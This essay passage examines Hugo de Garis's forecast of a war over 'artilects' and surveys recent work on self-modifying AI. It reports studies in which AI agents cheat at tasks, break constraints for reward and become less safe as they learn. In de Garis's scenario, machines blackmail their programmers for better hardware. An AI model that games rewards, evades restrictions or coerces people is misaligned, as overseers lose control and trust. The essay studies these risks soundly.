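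De Garis could answer that his argument doesn't require a machine to want anything at first. Bryson and Kime wrote that the human mix of abilities and desires comes from millions of years of evolution, and de Garis proposed to evolve machines too. Their own examples support him. In Tierra, an artificial-life system by Tom Ray, programs evolve to compete for computer resources. The internet worm of 1988 disabled many computers because of a programming mistake, although the worm had no intentions and its author didn't mean this to happen. De Garis's evolved circuits also fit poorly with their description of programs as things people design.

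Bryson and Kime could still treat the worm as a case of human carelessness, and building a Darwinian artilect as a much worse one. Their disagreement with de Garis would then be about whether audits can keep up with a machine that changes itself quickly.

### Self-modifying AI in 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a Darwinian artilect so far is a system for writing software, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot,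 which covers several programming languages.

Like de Garis, Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead of trying to prove in advance that it would help. But the language model proposed changes based on the code, so they were far from random. The system discarded agents that could no longer edit code and kept other weak agents as files, since they might be useful ancestors of later agents.

Humans kept control of its top-level structures. The underlying language model never changed, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

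The leading laboratories now use their models to help build the next ones, but their reports differ on how much this speeds up progress. People at these companies still set many of the goals and decide what to release. Current models mostly do what their developers intend, but they sometimes cheat at tasks or get around restrictions.

Researchers have also found that agents can become less safe as they learn from experience. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through three rounds of software tasks and write down the strategies it had learned. With these notes, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, even though the language model itself had not changed. In another experiment, models trained on tasks they had set themselves became steadily less safe over 200 training steps.

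*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar drift in agents that earned high rewards by breaking their constraints, and found that agents can pick up this behaviour by imitating each other. *SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues did not show that self-modification caused the failures they saw. A fall of 45 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but any long set of coding notes might make a model less likely to refuse, whoever wrote them.

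If the drift is real, it works differently from the one de Garis described. The agents' updates were meant to improve their success on tasks, and nothing in the updates preserved caution. Researchers could measure the change with ordinary tests, and the agents were nowhere near too intelligent for people to study. De Garis also treated obedient machines and self-modifying ones as separate types, but Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused almost every harmful request until it began to learn from its own work.

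## How a disagreement over artilects was supposed to become a war

People who think nobody could control an artilect can refuse to build one. De Garis expected many to refuse and others to go ahead anyway, and he thought the war between the two sides would kill billions of people.

In the 1990 essay, de Garis explained why a ban would probably fail. Only a world state could enforce one everywhere, and he doubted that such a state would exist within the 20 to 50 years he had in mind. Military rivalry would also undermine a ban. Even if a ban took hold, people would disagree about whether to keep it for ever. He expected them to split into Cosmists and Terras, much as they had split into capitalists and communists, and to fight on "a planetary and military scale".

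He considered avoiding the war by sending the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build artilects and take the consequences. But the artilects might come back, and the Terras' defences would be no match for them.

By 1997, de Garis expected this escape route to start the war. He told *Wired* that the Terrans would attack the departing Cosmists with nuclear weapons, and that the Cosmists would foresee this and arm in secret. *Artilects & stuff* (Den Otter, 1999), a post to the Extropians mailing list for technological optimists, quoted him as calling a war with billions of deaths "almost inevitable" before 2100. In February 2001 de Garis saw "no way out", but De Garis and Halioris (2009) wrote only that the debate "has the potential to cause conflict on a global scale".

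### The Cosmist case

In the 2001 draft, de Garis explained the appeal of Cosmism with a story. An alien visits the Earth three billion years ago, when bacteria are the only life, and changes their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular life. As a result, there will never be plants, animals, Einstein or Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis expected his readers to see this as a tragedy, even though the rise of larger creatures was bad for the bacteria they ate. He argued that people who refuse to build artilects would be doing what the alien did, and that they can't imagine what would be lost, just as a mouse can't study general relativity.

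In the 2008 paper, de Garis added that people live for 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars, so their concerns look small. Cosmism would also give scientists a religion that fits with science, in which they build the gods. In the February 2001 essay, he valued one artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings.

The story about bacteria is a better argument against stopping evolution forever than for building artilects soon. Bacteria also survived the rise of larger creatures, whereas Cosmists accept that people may not survive artilects. If people are too limited to recognize what artilects would achieve, they can't tell whether it would be worth dying for.

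### The Terran case

The Terrans argue from self-defence. In the draft, de Garis had them say that nobody can predict how evolved circuits will behave, so nobody can quantify the risk of extinction. They say factory tests wouldn't solve this, because a machine of human intelligence might rapidly become far more intelligent during the test. They conclude that the only way to keep the risk at zero is never to build artilects.

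They also object that the Cosmists would be gambling with other people's lives. Someone may risk their own life for a great goal, but billions of people who reject the goal would share the danger, however far away the Cosmists went. This objection doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk, but the risk must be more than trivial, since people impose tiny risks on strangers whenever they drive.

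De Garis expected a less rational argument to be just as powerful. People instinctively fear the unfamiliar, and if several billion of them lived in fear of their machines, that would be a harm whether or not the machines were dangerous.

### What risk would justify a strike?

De Garis asked what risk of extinction anyone would accept, and named 0.00000000001 percent, or one chance in ten trillion. With the six billion people then alive, the expected loss at that risk is 0.0006 lives.

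By the same arithmetic, a strike that killed a million Cosmists and removed the danger would save lives on average only if the risk of extinction were above one in 6,000. If the strike set off a war that killed a billion people, the risk would have to be above one in six, and if the war killed three billion, above one in two.

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which makes it much worse than the deaths of those now alive. But at de Garis's example risk, justifying a million deaths would take about 10¹⁹ future people, roughly a hundred million times as many as have ever lived.

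The Cosmist arithmetic is just as extreme. If one artilect is worth 10³⁶ people, one chance in 10²⁶ of creating it would justify the certain death of all six billion humans. A Cosmist who believes this can't compromise with a Terran who accepts no risk at all.

But few people reason like either of them. Someone who thinks artilects would be valuable but dangerous has good reason to wait until they are safer. A Terran who refuses any risk of extinction should also fear starting the war, because de Garis thought it might kill almost everyone.

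### From an accident to a world war

The 2001 draft sets out the path to war in some detail:

1. Household robots become cleverer every year, and their owners begin to worry about how clever they will get.
2. Something goes badly wrong. A robot servant might poison its owners' drinks, for example, or a network of machines might blackmail its programmers for better hardware.
3. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Countries that depend on the industry, perhaps including Japan, hold out and may face an embargo.
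4. More accidents follow, and in time probably every country adopts the ban. Cosmists lose their jobs, and the authorities spy on them at home in case they build artilects in their basements.
5. The Cosmists form a secret society and prepare to fight.

De Garis presented everything after the fourth step as speculation. In 2008, he gave the Terrans a clearer motive for attacking. It will be too late to fight artilects once they exist, so the Terrans must strike first. They seize control of a world government and begin killing the Cosmists, who have seen this coming and strike back. De Garis now thought a world government likely by mid-century, whereas in 1990 he had argued that a ban would fail because there was none.

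De Garis's best argument for expecting a war is the first strike. Two sides may both prefer a deal and still fight if one is about to become overwhelmingly strong, because it can't credibly promise not to use that strength later. Inspections could make such a promise more credible, but only if artilect builders can't easily hide. Today's leading AI companies are easy to find because they spend billions of dollars on computing. But Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. If that continues, a system that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $130,000 in five years, making de Garis's basement builders much more plausible.

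It is also unclear who would have the weapons. If every country adopts Terran policies, the Cosmists would be a secret society fighting all the world's armed forces. De Garis expected them to include some of the richest and most powerful people on Earth, but that would not make them nearly as strong as their opponents. In the 2008 paper he expected Cosmism to become entrenched in the American and Chinese defence departments. That would give the Cosmists weapons, but the two countries would be arming against each other, not against the Terrans. Defence departments also want soldier robots that obey orders, which conflicts with the Cosmist wish for artilects to be free.

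### Why billions?

To estimate how many people the war would kill, de Garis graphed the deaths in earlier major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He then extended the curve to the late 21st century. An exponential curve through 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars and 75 million in the Second World War reaches about 7 billion by 2080.

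But the result depends heavily on which wars the graph includes. Starting from the First World War gives over 80 billion deaths, far more people than are likely to be alive. De Garis also left out the Taiping Rebellion in China in the mid-19th century, which by common estimates killed at least 20 million people. Including it would remove most of the rise before 1914. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. The graph also can't show that a major war will happen, only how deadly one might be.

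### Why "inevitable" goes too far

De Garis admitted that he had described the two camps in black-and-white terms "for dramatic effect", and that most people probably had some of both views. He still insisted that humanity would have to answer yes or no to building artilects. But people can delay, allow some machines and forbid others, or make permission depend on safety tests. His own scenario includes such a compromise, because the United Nations bans only machines above a certain level.

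Partial bans don't always need a world state either. In 1963, during the Cold War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They kept testing underground and building more bombs, so the treaty didn't end the rivalry, but it showed that enemies can agree on limits.

De Garis used votes at his public lectures as evidence of how deep the division would be. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually 40% to 60% did. But people who choose to attend a talk about artilects aren't typical of the public. De Garis also noted that most of his listeners, like him, were highly ambivalent, which makes them unlikely to fight for either side. He also expected most people to side with the Terrans in the end.

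Many people might also not care much. De Garis expected the public to tire of warnings and get used to clever machines, and his scenario relied on an accident to alarm them.

Others might want to merge with the machines. De Garis called this naive in 2001, but by 2008 he counted these "Cyborgs" as a third camp. He argued that merging would prevent a war only if everyone did it at the same rate. A few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry would far outperform the brain around it, so the Terrans would see an "artilect in human disguise" and hate it just as much. This argument depends on the same hardware forecast as the asteroid-sized computers. With weaker implants, people would differ by degrees, and it would be much harder to say who was on which side.

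Finally, artilects might arrive before the camps have formed, if the take-off came much sooner than de Garis expected.

### The worried builder

In the 1990 essay, de Garis compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about nuclear war when they learned that the uranium atom could split. He later compared himself with Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and worried early about bombs. Yet in 1939 Szilard helped persuade the American government to take an interest in the bomb, because he feared that Germany would get it first. His example supports de Garis's point that rivalry can push even worried scientists to build what they fear. But de Garis had no test for artilects comparable to Szilard's test of his own idea, which was to measure whether splitting uranium releases enough neutrons.

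De Garis mostly proposed discussion. In 1989 he called for a world conference, and in 1990 for a new branch of applied moral philosophy. By 2001 he was trying to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics". The only body he proposed that could enforce anything was a "skeleton world government" within a generation. He thought global telecommunications and a world language might make this less naive than it sounded, but he didn't say what powers the government would have or why rival states would join.

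When *Wired* asked de Garis in 1997 why he kept building brains, he answered, "ultimately I'm a Cosmist". In the 2001 draft, he wrote that he had been undecided for about ten years, until friends accused him of hypocrisy for expecting everyone else to choose. He now described himself as a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public. He said a pure Cosmist would have kept quiet and continued the work, but he wanted people to have the chance to stop it.

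De Garis didn't think people should stop artilect research yet, because he expected robots to do boring and dangerous work and create great wealth over the next 30 to 40 years. This conflicts with his prediction that the money in the industry would make it nearly impossible to stop. Waiting until the machines were useful would therefore miss the best opportunity for a ban.

He is apparently still torn on the matter. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), which summarizes a 90-minute interview, describes him as impressed by current AI systems, which he treats almost as intellectual companions, but doubtful that people can guarantee control of machines that keep improving themselves.

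### How others received the war scenario

Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compared de Garis with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also imagined advanced machines in space and people on Earth. Moravec expected a period of stability in which the machines would leave Earth alone while their skills matured, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to chase the Cosmists into space and try to destroy them. The forecasts differ mainly in whether people on Earth would tolerate a growing danger they couldn't control.

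On the same mailing list, Spike Jones asked which team he should join if he thought that artilects were extremely dangerous but could not be stopped for ever, and that responsible people should therefore develop them carefully. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Artilects & stuff*, suggested the "Grown-Ups Team". He also accused de Garis of imagining that a debate would settle the matter instead of a war. That accusation was wrong, since den Otter's message had quoted the prediction of war. Still, the scheme has no place for Jones's position, which is neither Cosmist nor Terran.

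Yudkowsky (2000) also questioned whether de Garis cared about preventing the war or just enjoyed looking concerned on television. De Garis's 2001 draft gave critics some reason to wonder. In it he recalled more than 150 media appearances for an earlier campaign on men's liberation, and said they had taught him how to push a new ideology. His talent for publicity doesn't mean that his warning was insincere or false, however.

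Goertzel, in his profile *Hugo de Garis*, was more sympathetic. He pointed out that de Garis was building what he feared, while other technologists who gave warnings at the time, such as Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, worked on things only indirectly related to their fears. Goertzel doubted that there would be another world war, and thought that if one came it would be about religion, money and national pride. But he expected the quarrel over AI to become a large part of public debate, mixed with these older conflicts.

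The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco hoped for a peaceful separation, in which the Cosmists would leave for the stars and keep an embassy on Earth for Terrans who wanted to follow. He was confident that the Cosmists wouldn't start a war, because people were becoming kinder, even to animals. Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, replied that Prisco was writing in the age of the largest meat industry ever, which has moved cruelty out of sight into factories and slaughterhouses. Another weakness in Prisco's argument is that the Terrans strike first in de Garis's scenario because they fear artilects, so kind Cosmists wouldn't reassure them.

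Scholars of religion have found an older pattern in such forecasts. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular books about AI and robotics: alienation from the present world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live in it. An essay from the Social Science Research Council adds that in these stories, a period of upheaval must come before paradise.

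De Garis's "pathetic little lives" and godlike machines fit the first two features well. The third fits only his Cyborgs, since ordinary people may die out. His war is also not a necessary step to paradise, because the Terrans might win it and prevent artilects from being built. The religious pattern may help explain why the story is appealing, but it isn't evidence for or against the forecast.

### Other kinds of Cosmism

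De Garis took the term "Cosmist" from "cosmos" and admitted that he had chosen it to flatter his own side. An older Russian cosmism goes back to the 19th-century librarian Nikolai Fyodorov, who wanted science to bring back everyone who had ever died and settle other worlds to make room for them. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky is its other famous figure. De Garis's Cosmists also look to space, but unlike Fyodorov they are willing to risk every human life to build artilects.

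Goertzel and Prisco later used the word "Cosmism" for ideas closer to Fyodorov's. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Goertzel expected people to merge with technology, so many of his Cosmists would count as Cyborgs in de Garis's scheme. In *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism* (2015), Prisco imagined evolved descendants of humans spreading to the stars and described this vision as essentially equivalent to religion. He also hoped that advanced beings would resurrect the dead and turn love and compassion into a driving force of the universe.

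### The politics of 2025 and 2026

De Garis was right about military pressure. McKay (2026), in *The Future of War Is These Four Jerks, Apparently*, reported that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, at the same level as Cyber Command and with its own four-star commander. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, expects AI to exceed human abilities within about a decade and calls for a new philosophy of war, "techno-eschatology". But these plans concern wars between states, and buying autonomous weapons doesn't make an army Cosmist.

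Some opponents of AI have adopted de Garis's picture of the conflict. *Countdown to Gigadeath* warns that some people in the US and China would sacrifice humanity to create a digital god. The closest match to the Cosmists is probably effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022 and wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Its founders wrote that they had no particular loyalty to biological life. The companies trying to build superintelligence generally say they want it to stay under human control, so by de Garis's definition they are not Cosmists, even if he would expect them to fail to control it.

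On the other side, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, so the division doesn't follow the usual party lines. The institute, which campaigns for restrictions, released a poll at about the same time in which 64% of US adults said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. That figure combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban. De Garis gave his lecture audiences only a yes or a no, so those who wanted to wait had no way to say so.
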